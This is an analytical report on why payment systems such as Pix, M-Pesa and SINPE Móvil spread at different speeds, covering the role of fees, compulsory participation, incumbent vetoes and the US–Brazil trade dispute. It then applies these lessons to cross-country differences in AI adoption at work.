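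Only countries where ownership changed during the period can help distinguish between these possibilities. Frost and colleagues say that uses, foreign links and non-bank access changed over time, but they don't mention changes in ownership. Their estimate for ownership must therefore rest on very few countries. They get similar results without country effects, but that version compares 13 countries that differ in many other ways. And when a feature never changes, 79 months of data on one country provide little more information about its effect than a single observation.

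The effects of extra uses and foreign links are easier to estimate, but they are harder to interpret because operators have more reason to add bill payments or a link to a neighbouring country when a system is already growing. The regression controls for growth in the previous month, but this helps only if operators don't plan more than a month ahead.

Frost and colleagues also acknowledge a possible Nickell bias, which arises when a regression includes both country effects and last month's value of the outcome. This matters less because the bias is small. The bias in *ρ* is roughly *−(1 + ρ)/(T − 1)*, where *T* is the number of months per country. With 79 months and a true *ρ* of 0.5, that is about −0.02.

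The biggest gap is that Frost and colleagues had no suitable data on whether banks were compelled to join. If public owners are more likely to compel them, part of any effect of compulsion would be mistaken for an effect of ownership.

Some of the article's descriptive figures also need checking before anyone reuses them. It reports 27 fast payments per person per month in Brazil, which would be nearly 70 billion a year. But its own total for 2022 is 8.7 billion, and Sampaio and Ornelas report 42 billion for 2023.

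### Which rules deserve weight in a forecast

The evidence is strongest for low fees and simple enrolment, and the best of it comes from inside Costa Rica. Since 2000, the central bank has run an older fast payment system, now called PIN, in which the sender needs the recipient's full account number and banks set their own fees. PIN and SINPE Móvil have the same owner and operator, so ownership can't explain why Costa Ricans made 71 payments per head through SINPE Móvil in 2022 and only 4 through PIN. The comparison isn't perfect, because PIN is meant for large transfers. Its average transfer is $5,725, compared with about $30 for SINPE Móvil.

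Brazil's older bank transfers had similar drawbacks. They worked only in business hours, usually cost a flat fee and required all of the recipient's bank details.

*Adoption and welfare effects of payment innovations* (2026) estimates how sensitive people in Peru are to fees, using the market shares of seven ways to pay between January 2019 and April 2024. In its model, a fee of a third of a US cent per payment would lower the share of digital wallets by 0.31 percentage points. Removing round-the-clock instant transfers would lower it by about 16 points, and ending payments through shop terminals would lower it by 26. I would not rely on the two larger numbers, because they assume conditions very different from those in the data, but they suggest that where a wallet works can matter at least as much as a small fee.

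There is moderate evidence that compulsory participation speeds adoption. It is the best explanation for Pix's speed, because SINPE Móvil took about seven years to reach half of people over 15, while Pix signed up two-thirds of adults in little more than a year. But no study isolates its effect, and India and Sweden succeeded without it, while Mexico failed even though participation was compulsory. A forecaster should treat compulsory participation as a quick way to bring most accounts into a system, then check whether customers can easily find the service in their bank's app.

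The case for non-bank access is weaker, although access has the largest single effect in the BIS regression and non-bank apps were important in India. Swish did well without any non-banks. In Costa Rica, the number of providers offering SINPE Móvil rose from 17 in 2017 to 43 in 2024, but many of them may have joined because it was already popular. Non-bank access probably matters most where banks have little interest in promoting the service.

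Public ownership of a payment system deserves little weight of its own in a forecast. It matters mainly because a central bank that owns the system can set low fees and order banks to join, and a forecaster can observe both directly.

Even with favourable rules, it is hard to predict when a payment system will take off. Pix took months and SINPE Móvil took five years, so a forecast made at launch needs a wide range for timing. The table's four successes out of six are also not a reliable guide to how often fast payment systems succeed, because more than 100 jurisdictions have one and researchers tend to write about those that did extremely well or, like CoDi, disappointed.

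## Identify who can block or slow the change: banks, card networks and regulators

Brazil's central bank could write the rules for Pix because no bank or card company had the power to stop it. In other countries, firms that earn money from existing payment methods have kept rivals out for years. A forecaster therefore needs to know who would lose income from a new technology and how they could block or slow it.

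### How an incumbent firm delays a rival

Banks often lobby over who may hold a licence. They can argue that money in a phone account is a deposit, which in most countries only a bank may take. They can also lobby to raise the cost of mobile payments. According to *Actor-based incentives for the restriction of mobile payments in developing countries* (Adelman, 2015), Zimbabwe's bankers' association persuaded the central bank in 2013 to raise charges on mobile transfers, which doubled the cost of each one. The mobile service EcoCash still came to dominate everyday payments when cash ran short a few years later.

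An incumbent can also refuse to connect with its rivals. After M-Pesa made it the incumbent in Kenya, Safaricom barred its agents, the shops that handled M-Pesa cash, from working for competitors. This lasted until July 2014, when the competition authority ordered Safaricom to open its network of 85,000 agents.

Incumbents can also try to buy the entrant. In January 2020, Visa agreed to pay $5.3 billion for Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts and was planning a way to pay online without a card. The US Department of Justice sued, arguing that Visa wanted to remove a threat to its debit card business, and the companies abandoned the deal a year after announcing it.

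When incumbents copy an entrant's product, they hurt the entrant but can speed up adoption of the technology. After the payment app Venmo became popular, large American banks launched a similar service, Zelle, inside their own apps in 2017. At that point, forecasters should have lowered their estimates of Venmo's market share and raised their estimates of how many Americans would send money by phone.

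### When blocking is worth the cost

*Monopoly Rights: A Barrier to Riches*, a 1999 paper by the economists Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott, argues that resistance of this kind helps explain why some countries are poor. In the paper's model, a group in each industry has the sole right to supply the labour that the current technology needs. A firm with a better technology can enter only if it first spends enough to overcome the group's resistance. The more firmly the state protects the group, the more the firm has to spend, and if that is more than it expects to earn, the industry keeps the old technology. Parente and Prescott calculated that ending such rights could roughly triple a country's output without any extra labour or capital. That figure depends on the levels of protection assumed in the model, so it only indicates how large the effect could be.

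A made-up example shows why a small group can defeat a large one. Suppose a new payment system would save 40 million people $10 a year each, or $400 million in total. Of that, $150 million is fees that five banks now collect, so the country as a whole would gain $250 million a year. But each bank would lose $30 million a year, enough to justify hiring lawyers and lobbyists, while no customer would spend more than a few dollars to defend the new system.

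Whether a bank fights also depends on its chances. If a campaign costs *C* and has a probability *q* of delaying the new system by *T* years, a bank that would lose *L* a year gains from fighting when

*q × L × T > C*

With a 25% chance of a three-year delay, the expected benefit to each bank is $22.5 million, so a $20 million campaign is worthwhile. With a 10% chance, the expected benefit is only $9 million, and the bank is better off adapting. A veto matters because it raises this chance, *q*. On this argument, we should expect delay where a few firms would bear large losses and can also stop the change, and much less delay where either condition is missing.

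Comin and Hobijn tested part of this in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (2009), with data on 20 technologies in 23 countries. They found that how easily lobbies can obtain barriers under a country's political institutions matters most when a new technology threatens a close predecessor. They expected this because only then does an incumbent have income to defend. The evidence is indirect, since they did not observe lobbying, but the pattern is hard to explain by general differences in the quality of government, which should affect all new technologies alike.

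### M-Pesa in Kenya, and why it did not spread everywhere

Kenya had no law on mobile money when Safaricom asked to launch M-Pesa, so the central bank had to decide whether the company would be taking deposits. It concluded that Safaricom would not, because customers' money would sit in a trust account at a commercial bank, and Safaricom would not lend it out or keep the interest. The central bank wrote in February 2007 that it had no objection, and M-Pesa opened the following month.

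The banks' most serious attempt to stop M-Pesa came too late. After they lobbied against it, the acting finance minister ordered an audit in December 2008. By then the service had several million customers, and the central bank publicly defended it in January 2009. The Kenyan state also had a financial reason to protect M-Pesa, because it owned 60% of Safaricom when the service started and 35% after selling shares in 2008.

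By contrast, Nigeria's central bank issued a framework in 2009 that allowed banks and some other licensed companies to run mobile money services, but not phone companies. In 2017, about 6% of adults in Nigeria had a mobile money account, compared with roughly three-quarters in Kenya. In 2018 the central bank created a restricted banking licence that phone companies' subsidiaries could apply for, and MTN and Airtel started services under it in 2022.

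The table combines these rules with Adelman's counts of bank branches and mobile money agents, the shops where customers deposit and withdraw cash.

| Country | Could a phone company run mobile money? | Bank branches per 100,000 adults | Agents per 100,000 adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Yes, with customers' money in trust at a bank | 5.5 | 484.6 |
| Uganda | Yes, with a partner bank | 2.6 | 276.2 |
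| Nigeria | No, until the 2018 change | 5.8 | 36.5 |
| South Africa | Only with a partner bank | 10.4 | 10.6 |

Kenya and Nigeria had almost the same number of branches per adult, but Kenya had 13 times as many agents. Phone companies could recruit agents cheaply because they already supplied thousands of small shops with airtime, but Nigeria's rule excluded these companies. Lock-in is a poor explanation for Nigeria because only about 40% of adults there had an account of any kind in 2017.

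The rule was probably not the only cause. Safaricom had most of Kenya's phone customers, which gave M-Pesa a large network from the start, and no Nigerian company was as dominant. After 2022, the Nigerian phone companies' services still did not grow as M-Pesa had, because many Nigerians were already using bank apps or newer payment companies such as OPay. When a veto ends, a forecaster should not expect adoption to jump to the level of a country that never had a veto.

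The need for a bank partner may not fully explain why M-Pesa failed in South Africa. Adelman notes that South African law defines taking deposits so broadly that a phone company effectively needs a bank. Vodacom, Safaricom's sister company, launched M-Pesa there with one bank in 2010, tried again with another in 2014 and closed the service in 2016, when it had about 76,000 active users. But Uganda also expected phone companies to work with banks, and its mobile money subscribers rose from 2.9 million to 8.9 million in 2012 while the number of bank accounts stayed at 4.9 million.

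A more important difference is that South Africans needed M-Pesa less. The share of people with a bank account rose from 46% in 2004 to 75% in 2014, helped by a cheap basic account that several banks introduced together. Adelman describes such accounts as one way banks defend themselves against mobile money. That may well have been their purpose, but they gave customers a service they could use, so the result looks more like lock-in than obstruction.

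A strong entrant can often cope with having to find a partner bank. But the requirement blocks entry if no bank has a reason to agree, or if the bank must control the product. *An Empirical Examination of Why Mobile Money Schemes Ignite...* (Evans and Pirchio, 2015) found that insisting on a central role for banks was generally fatal to a new service.

### Card fees and rewards in the United States

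The way American banks price cards discourages shoppers from switching to a rival payment method, so no regulator had to forbid one. When a shopper pays by credit card, the shop pays a fee, most of which goes to the bank that issued the card. The bank passes part of that on to the shopper as cashback or airline miles.

On a typical $100 card purchase in America, the shop pays roughly $2.25 in fees and the shopper gets a reward worth roughly $1.50. Suppose a new app that moves money directly from the shopper's bank account would cost the shop $0.50. If the shop charges everyone the same price, a shopper who switches to the app saves the shop $1.75 but loses the $1.50 reward.

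The shop could offer a discount for using the app. It would gain from any discount below $1.75, and the shopper would want at least $1.50, so they have 25 cents to share. In general, if *m* is the shop's fee for cards, *n* its fee for the new method and *r* the reward, a discount can make both better off only if

*m − n > r*

The new method therefore has to cost the shop less than $0.75 per $100, a third of what the card costs. 25 cents is a small incentive for a shop to put up a sign and train its staff, or for a shopper to install an app.

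Rewards don't fully explain Americans' attachment to cards. Federal rules that took effect in 2011 capped the fee that large banks receive for a debit purchase at 21 cents plus 0.05% of the price, and allowed an extra cent for fraud prevention, which comes to 27 cents on a $100 purchase. Many banks then ended their debit rewards, yet in 2025 slightly more Americans preferred to pay in person by debit card than by credit card. The cap also left new payment apps little room to undercut debit cards, because a shop that pays around 30 cents for a debit purchase has no reason to promote an app that costs it 50 cents.

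Card rewards mainly slow phone payments that bypass the card. A shopper who adds a credit card to Apple Pay keeps the rewards, so the banks lose little and have no reason to object. A forecaster should therefore expect card-based phone wallets and payments from bank accounts to grow at very different speeds in the United States.

### Why Brazil's large banks did not stop Pix

Brazil looks like a country where banks would be likely to block a new payment system. When Pix launched, five banks held about 85% of banking assets, and its free instant payments would replace transfers they charged for.

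But they had no veto. According to the Central Bank of Brazil's report on Pix, a 2013 law gave the central bank a mandate to promote competition and financial inclusion in payments. It first asked the industry to propose a solution, in a working group of about 130 institutions that met from May 2018, and warned that it might step in. In December 2018 it indicated that it would run the system. *Brazilian Fast Payment System* (Duarte and Almeida, 2025), a presentation for the central bank, lists poor coordination in the private sector among the reasons for building Pix.

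The banks also stood to lose only a modest amount from Pix. Fees from current accounts made up only about 6% of the five banks' operating revenue. That income fell by about R$2.6 billion in total after Pix replaced paid transfers, but at three of the five it had almost recovered by the end of 2021. Pix also brought them new customers. The state owned two of the five, and all of them depended on the central bank's goodwill in far more profitable business, such as trading government bonds. In the inequality above, *q* was close to zero, *L* was modest and *C* was high.

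The working group later became a permanent advisory body. It gave the banks a say in the technical details without letting them decide whether Pix would exist. The Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy, a British research centre, considers this body central to Pix's success.

Brazil's central bank also had considerable power to block payment services. On 15 June 2020, five months before the central bank opened Pix, its own payment system, WhatsApp announced a service in Brazil that would run on cards. The central bank suspended it eight days later, citing risks to competition, efficiency and privacy. WhatsApp believed the central bank had acted because the service could compete with Pix, according to PYMNTS's *Brazil Champions Pix in Face of US Probe*. The central bank let the service start in 2021, after Pix had gained tens of millions of users. A strong regulator that builds its own system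 can speed up the spread of a technology while delaying some of the companies that offer it.

### Resistance from abroad

The card networks had more to lose than the banks. Pix accounted for around 42% of online purchases in Brazil in 2025, narrowly ahead of credit cards (The Next Web, 2026). In 2022, the head of Mastercard's Brazilian business called for Pix to become independent of the central bank, saying the bank "cannot compete and regulate at the same time". Visa and Mastercard could not change Brazil's rules, but their complaint also reached the US government.

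On 15 July 2025, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to retaliate against foreign practices that it finds unreasonable and a burden on its commerce. The USTR (2025) announcement listed six subjects, including ethanol, deforestation and "digital trade and electronic payment services", but did not name Pix.

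USTR issued its official findings on 1 June 2026. In its press release, USTR (2026) wrote that Brazil had disadvantaged American payment companies through "policies that favor its national champion", again without naming Pix. But the full notice of determination mentions Pix more than twenty times, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. USTR objects to compulsory membership for large institutions, free use for individuals and capped fees for businesses. It also objects that banks must display Pix at least as prominently as competing services, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

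USTR also found that the central bank has a conflict of interest because it is both regulator and operator. These complaints are about the same rules that probably made Pix spread so quickly.

Brazil's government replied in its *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026) that no rule singles out American firms. It pointed out that Google had been the largest company starting Pix payments on customers' behalf, that Visa had permission to take part, and that the Federal Reserve, too, runs a payment system, FedNow, while supervising banks. That comparison is only partly convincing, because American banks can choose not to join FedNow. Brazil also argued that the overwhelming majority of Pix participants had joined voluntarily. That is true by number of institutions, but Pix would have suffered most without the large banks, which had to join.

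Even some critics of the rules did not want Pix to fail. The CCIA (2026), an American technology industry group, agreed that the central bank's dual role was a problem and asked for its two functions to be separated, but it also wrote that Pix had helped American companies reach Brazilian customers.

On 15 July 2026, USTR imposed a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods, effective 22 July, citing all six subjects (USTR, 2026). Its press release mentions electronic payment services but not Pix, and nobody outside the US government can say how much of the tariff is due to Pix. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 Investigation into Brazil’s Acts, Policies, and Practices* (2025) notes that some members of Congress considered the case politically motivated, and that observers wondered whether it might be used to replace tariffs imposed under emergency powers if courts struck those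 down. The emergency tariffs were invalid by February 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil* (2026).

The dispute is still growing. On 25 November 2026, USTR proposed a further 10% tariff on Brazilian aircraft and a duty on some sugar to "help bring Brazil to the table", in the words of the trade representative, Jamieson Greer (Xinhua, *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports*, 2026). Brazil's government called this pressure to change its rules on Pix, among other things, and said it would not yield (Xinhua, *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs*, 2026). A hearing is due on 14 January 2027.

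So far the pressure has not visibly slowed Pix, which was still gaining users in November. The investigation began almost five years after Pix launched, and PYMNTS's *Brazil’s Pix Instant Payments System at Center of US Trade Dispute* reports that Brazilian politicians of the left and right have defended it. The pressure could have a greater effect on countries that have not yet built such a system. If a country exports a lot to the United States, its government now has a reason to make membership voluntary or leave the system to private banks, and either choice could slow adoption. USTR has already raised similar concerns about India's UPI.

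Foreign pressure has also often failed to open markets. According to the Atlantic Council, the United States challenged China's limits on foreign card companies at the World Trade Organization in 2010 and won parts of the case in 2012, but the companies still faced years of licensing delays.

### When incumbent firms help, and when regulators are right to wait

Swedish banks built the payment app Swish even though they were the incumbents. It started as a way for people to pay each other, which they had mostly done in cash. Banks earn little from cash and pay to store, count and transport it, so the app replaced something that cost them money. If it had started by replacing card payments in shops, the banks would have had more reason to hesitate.

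A firm's position on a new technology can change. In 2012, the Kenyan bank that held M-Pesa's trust account joined Safaricom in launching M-Shwari, a savings and loan service that gave the bank access to millions of customers it could not have reached through branches. Phone companies do not always welcome mobile money either. Adelman points out that many Africans used to send one another airtime as a substitute for money, which was very profitable for the companies, and that mobile money threatened this income. A forecaster needs to know which of a firm's products the new technology would replace and how much the firm earns from them.

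Some delay would be sensible even if there were no incumbent firms. Instant payments help thieves as well as customers, because the money is gone before anyone can stop it. After robbers began forcing people to send them money by Pix, Brazil's central bank required a standard limit of R$1,000 on night-time transfers between individuals, starting in October 2021. If a phone company holds the savings of half a country, its failure could be as damaging as a bank's. Nigeria had some reason to be cautious about phone companies, given how completely Safaricom came to dominate payments in Kenya.

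Regulators may write the same rule to limit a risk or to protect an incumbent firm, and they rarely admit to protecting incumbents. One sign that the concern is about risk is that the regulator sets a condition the entrant can meet. Kenya's central bank worried about customers' money and accepted a trust account as a safeguard. Nigeria's framework offered phone companies no safeguard that would have let them in. Another sign is whether the rule applies equally to incumbents that pose the same risk.

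### Questions that reveal a veto

These questions distinguish people who can stop a technology from those who only dislike it. Most of the answers are in licensing laws, annual reports and responses to public consultations.

1. Whose permission does the technology need before it can start? M-Pesa needed one letter from one institution. If a service can open without a licence, its opponents can only try to stop it afterwards. Where a professional body decides who may practise, as in medicine or law, it may hold the veto.
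2. Does the entrant depend on something its rivals control, such as bank accounts, shops or a network? If so, they can delay it without any help from the state.
3. How much of the opponents' income is at risk? Brazil's banks stood to lose part of a business that brought in 6% of their revenue, whereas fees on card payments are the core of Visa's and Mastercard's income.
4. Are the losers few and organised? Five banks with a trade association can agree on a campaign within weeks. Thousands of small shops usually cannot.
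5. Does anyone powerful gain from the change? Kenya's government owned most of Safaricom, and Brazil's central bank was promoting its own system.
6. How many people already use it? A ban becomes much more costly to a government once millions of voters would notice. The risk of a veto is therefore highest before launch, and a forecaster should lower it as use grows.
7. Have the same opponents blocked something before, and for how long? Nigeria's phone companies waited nine years for a route into the market and about four more before MTN and Airtel opened. Past delays of this kind give a better starting estimate than the opponents' public statements.
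8. Would a specific safeguard satisfy the objector? If a regulator has named one, the delay will probably last about as long as it takes to build. If it keeps adding new conditions after the entrant has met the old ones, the forecaster should allow for a much longer wait.

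## Test which of these causes operate for AI

Phone payments spread slowly where shops and shoppers had to switch together, where people already had good cards, and where banks or regulators could keep new services out. Some of these causes are weaker for AI, and others are stronger. Most of the evidence so far is about chatbots rather than agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), so conclusions about agents depend more on reasoning about how they work.

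### Coordination

A chatbot is as useful to its first user in a town as to its thousandth. Individual use should therefore have no tipping point, and no country should get stuck at 5% adoption because too few people use chatbots. Consistent with this, the OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* estimates that average use in the countries of the Global Partnership on AI rose from about 18% of the population in January 2025 to 28% a year later. The estimate is based on visits to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

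But Pix spread even faster in Brazil, so a well-coordinated network can outpace a product that needs no coordination. Even without a coordination problem, countries can differ for many other reasons, as the gap between Kenya's and the UAE's user shares shows.

People still influence one another's use of AI, mainly by showing what it can do. In April 2025, Koreans filled social media with ChatGPT pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. Microsoft credits this craze with bringing in millions of first-time users, many of whom apparently went on to use AI for other things. A short push had a lasting effect, as it did in India's cash shortage, but here learning alone can explain it. Cullen's survey experiment also showed no sign of a strong network effect, since news about competitors did not significantly change firms' plans for AI.

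Use at work depends more on other people, since an employee may need permission, a licence or access to company files. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. On average, 51% used generative AI outside their jobs and 34% for their jobs. Countries differed less outside work. Americans were 11–41% more likely than workers in the European countries to use AI privately, depending on the country, and 18–68% more likely to use it for their jobs. We would expect this if other people's decisions held back use at work, although differences in the kinds of jobs people have could produce the same pattern.

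Many workers have adopted AI faster than their organisations. In a Microsoft survey described in Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026), only 26% of AI users worldwide thought their leaders clearly agreed on an AI strategy. The figure was 24% in Singapore, which ranks second in the world by user share.

Coordination matters most when AI changes work that several organisations share. Suppose a hospital referral can be automated only if the family doctor, the hospital and the insurer all have suitable systems. If 60% of each group have them, independently of the other groups, about 22% of referrals can be automated (0.6³). At 90%, about 73% can be.

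An agent can avoid part of this problem by using another company's website as a person would, which requires no changes by that company. But the company can refuse. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its shopping agent from buying things on Amazon's site for customers. So agents will probably spread faster within companies than between them.

### Existing technology and leapfrogging

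How much existing technology slows AI adoption depends on whether a company adds AI to it or replaces it. Suppose an insurer spends $1 million a year handling claims. Adding an AI feature to its current software would cost $20,000 and save $30,000 a year. Rebuilding the whole process around AI would cost $5 million and save $200,000 a year.

In Han and Wang's model, switching is worthwhile if the yearly saving is more than 5% of the joining cost. The feature would save the insurer $30,000 a year, far more than the $1,000 required. The rebuild would save $200,000 a year, less than the $250,000 required. Adding the feature first makes the rebuild even less attractive, because rebuilding would then save only another $170,000 a year. But if better AI raised the total saving from a rebuild to $300,000 a year, the insurer would gain by rebuilding even after adding the feature. Real companies usually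 demand a higher return than 5%, so they would wait longer to switch.

Most AI use so far looks like the added feature. Among the AI users in Bick and colleagues' surveys, 55% used it to write messages and other communications, 51% to look up information, and 46% to interpret, translate or summarise. In 2025, 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI for some purpose, but only 4% used it to produce goods or services. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) cites an experiment in which Microsoft's AI assistant for Office reduced the time workers spent on email but did not change the number or mix of their tasks.

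AI at work runs on the computers, digital records and internet connections that a company already has. In this way it is more like Apple Pay, which needs a card, than M-Pesa, which needed only a simple phone. A country with weak existing systems therefore has less to replace, but it also lacks some of the infrastructure that AI needs.

#### The 35-country workplace study

Henseke's study is the widest test of this in Europe. It uses a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, interviewed face to face, mostly in the first half of the year. Overall, 12% of workers used generative AI at work, and the share ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

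Henseke scored each occupation's exposure to AI by how many of its jobs consisted largely of tasks that AI could speed up. AI use ranged from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of workers to nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. Henseke then estimated how steeply use rose with exposure in each country. In Romania and Portugal it barely rose, because even workers in highly exposed occupations rarely used AI.

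The share of workers who used a computer all or nearly all the time was the best predictor of this slope (correlation of 0.88). With computer use held constant, a country's output per worker added almost nothing to the prediction (0.04). Countries where more workers received training still had steeper slopes (0.49), as did countries where jobs involved more problem-solving and other abstract tasks (0.41).

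The slope also correlates closely with a country's overall level of AI use (0.89). The two probably carry much the same information, because if use doubled in every occupation, the slope would double too. Henseke argues that the link is not automatic, because the slope would stay the same if use rose by the same number of percentage points in every occupation. The simplest reading is that countries where more people work at computers use more AI at work, which is the opposite of leapfrogging.

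Evidence from poorer countries supports the same conclusion. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, from October 2026, reports that about 23% of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43% in the United States, and that the gap is wider for advanced uses. It attributes the gap to unreliable electricity, slow broadband and low adult literacy. In sub-Saharan Africa, about 900 million people are still offline.

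Leapfrogging seems more likely outside offices, where AI can provide something scarce. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) classified 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. Schoolwork was the main use for most users in two-thirds of countries, and its share was higher in poorer countries (a rank correlation of −0.64 with income). A student who has no tutor gains more from a chatbot than one who already gets good help. But the data cover how people used the chatbot, not how many used it, and schoolwork's share may be higher in poor countries only because students make up more of the early users there.

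### Rules and vetoes

Rules have more often kept particular AI products out of countries than AI as a whole. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced a new version of its assistant, Siri AI, which iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get with that year's software update. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, Apple attributes this to the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to open up to rivals, and says regulators accepted none of its proposals. The EU blamed Apple, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Apple had delayed AI features there before, but this time it gave no timeline, according to Stan's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026).

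The delay removes an easy way to start using AI, since a phone's built-in assistant needs no separate app. People in Paris can still open ChatGPT, though, and Apple still planned to offer Siri AI on its computers in the EU. By Microsoft's measure, the share of people who use AI is close to 50% in France and Ireland, well above the American figure, so EU rules evidently don't prevent high individual use. The law may help adoption if it lets rival assistants onto the iPhone, much as Kenya's competition authority helped M-Pesa's rivals by opening Safaricom's network of shops to them.

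Chinese users also had to wait for Siri AI (Chen, 2026, *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*). OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking developers there from its models. Chinese companies offered alternatives, and DeepSeek dominated the market by late 2025. DeepSeek also had 56% of the market in Belarus and 49% in Cuba, where American services face restrictions too. Belarus, Iran and Russia were among the fifteen economies where AI use grew fastest between early 2025 and early 2026, according to Microsoft, although its data for Iran and Russia are weak. The absence of one company's product is therefore a poor predictor of future AI use in a country where another company offers a good substitute.

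Blocks can also be short. Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and the service returned four weeks later after OpenAI made changes to meet the regulator's privacy demands.

Vetoes are stronger in medicine and law, where only licensed people may do certain work. In January 2023, the company DoNotPay dropped a plan to have an AI feed arguments to a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. Its founder said bar officials had threatened prosecution. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy but still let licensed therapists use it for administrative work.

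Licensing rules stop AI from replacing professionals but usually let professionals use it. Bick and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with an AI diagnostic tool roughly doubled the number of scans they handled each month. Licensing should therefore limit the number of tasks AI takes over much more than the number of doctors and lawyers who use it. These cases do not show how much licensing contributes to differences between countries.

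### Why American workers use AI more than Europeans

Prices explain little of the gap in workplace AI use between the United States and Europe. A ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month in America and about €20 plus tax in Europe, and free versions are available in all seven countries that Bick and colleagues studied. Yet in January and February 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with an average of 32% in the six European countries, which ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain.

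The gap in depth of use is larger. Americans spent 5.2% of their working hours using AI, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy.

#### Differences in workers and firms

Part of the gap arises because countries have different workers and firms. University graduates were 25 percentage points more likely than other workers to use AI in their jobs. In the United States, 53% of people in workplaces with more than 250 employees used it, compared with 26% in those with fewer than ten. Bick and colleagues measured the contribution of such differences with an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a standard way of splitting a gap between two groups:

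*A_c − A_US = (X_c − X_US)·β_US + X_c·(β_c − β_US)*

*A* is the share of workers who use AI, *X* describes the mix of workers and firms, and *β* measures how strongly each characteristic is associated with use. The part before the plus sign is the effect of country *c* having a different mix from the United States. The part after it is the difference in use between similar workers in the two countries. (The published formula has *X_US* after the plus sign, but then the two parts do not add up exactly to the gap.)

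In a made-up example, half of American workers have office jobs, and 60% of office workers and 20% of others use AI, so 40% of all workers use it. In a European country, 40% of workers have office jobs, and 50% of office workers and 20% of others use AI, so 32% of all workers use it. If the US had the European country's mix of jobs, 36% of American workers would use AI. The mix of jobs therefore explains 4 points of the 8-point gap, and lower use among European office workers explains the other 4.

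In the real data, which combine surveys from 2025 and 2026, the average gap was 10.9 points. Differences in workers and firms accounted for 6.1 points, or about 55%. Two-thirds of that came from industry, occupation and firm size, and one-third from age, education and sex. Together, these differences explained the whole gap for Sweden but none of it for Britain, where even fewer people would use AI with the American mix of workers and firms.

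#### Management and encouragement

Employers seem to account for much of the rest. Workers use AI more if their employer rewards good performance, promotes on merit and deals with poor performance. AI use is 9.6 points higher where employers score one standard deviation higher on an index of these practices. Among British firms in 2023, AI use ranged from 2% in the worst-managed tenth to 20% in the best-managed tenth.

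But the index no longer predicts AI use once Bick and colleagues control for whether the employer encourages workers to use AI and provides AI tools and training. So good management probably matters because well-managed firms promote AI.

Encouragement is the strongest predictor of AI use. Among workers who got neither tools nor training from their employer, 47% of those with encouragement used AI, compared with 10% of those without it. Among workers who got only tools, 21% used AI. AI training made no difference once the researchers controlled for encouragement and tools. In the United States, 42% of employees had both encouragement and tools, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy.

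Employer encouragement alone accounts for 80% of the average gap. Together with differences in workers and firms, it accounts for more than 95% of the gap in every European country except Britain, where the figure is 67%. The 80% and the 55% cannot be added because they overlap. For example, employers encourage AI more in the industries and occupations where it is most useful.

Bick and colleagues stress that none of this establishes cause. Employers have more reason to encourage AI where their staff already use it successfully, and enthusiastic users may be more likely to notice encouragement. If encouragement caused the 37-point difference between 47% and 10%, encouraging another 10% of the workforce would raise use by 3.7 points. A forecaster should treat 3.7 points as an upper limit.

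Henseke puts more weight on workers themselves. In the 35-country data, people in occupations exposed to AI were more likely to use it if they had a degree, did demanding mental work or had a say in how their workplace was run. This suggests that many start using AI on their own initiative. But workers' influence did not explain differences in AI use between countries.

Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?* traces weaker management in Europe to less competition, more family-run firms, and employment laws that make it harder to reward good workers and deal with bad ones. These causes change slowly, so the gap could last many years. But telling staff to try AI is easy, and a badly managed firm can copy that from a competitor without changing anything else.

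#### France ranks high on one measure and low on another

These explanations apply to AI use at work and may not explain Microsoft's estimates of the share of people who use AI. In early 2026, Microsoft put that share at 47.8% in France and 31.3% in the United States. In Bick and colleagues' survey, however, 28% of French workers used AI for their jobs, compared with 43% of American workers, and private use was also higher among Americans.

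Microsoft counts students and other people without jobs, but that seems unlikely to reverse such a large gap. Its adjustments for devices and phones may be part of the reason. The survey could be wrong too, but Eurostat's household survey gives a similar figure for use at work in France. French employers seldom encourage AI, but a forecaster predicting the share of people who use it should not lower the estimate for France for that reason.

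### Language and South Korea's rapid rise

Language matters more for AI than it did for payments. A payment app needs only a few menus in the local language, but a chatbot that writes bad Korean works poorly for most Koreans.

*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compares countries whose main language has very little text online with all others. In 2025, the average AI user share was 9.9% in the first group and 21.3% in the second. Adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age reduced the gap to 2.1 percentage points. By this estimate, the user share in the first group would be about a fifth higher without the language disadvantage, but language explains less than a fifth of the original gap.

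The estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.8 points, and two of the four methods tried gave intervals that just include zero. The classification of countries is also rough. Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo count as well served, presumably because French is an official language in both, but Côte d'Ivoire does not, even though French is its official language too.

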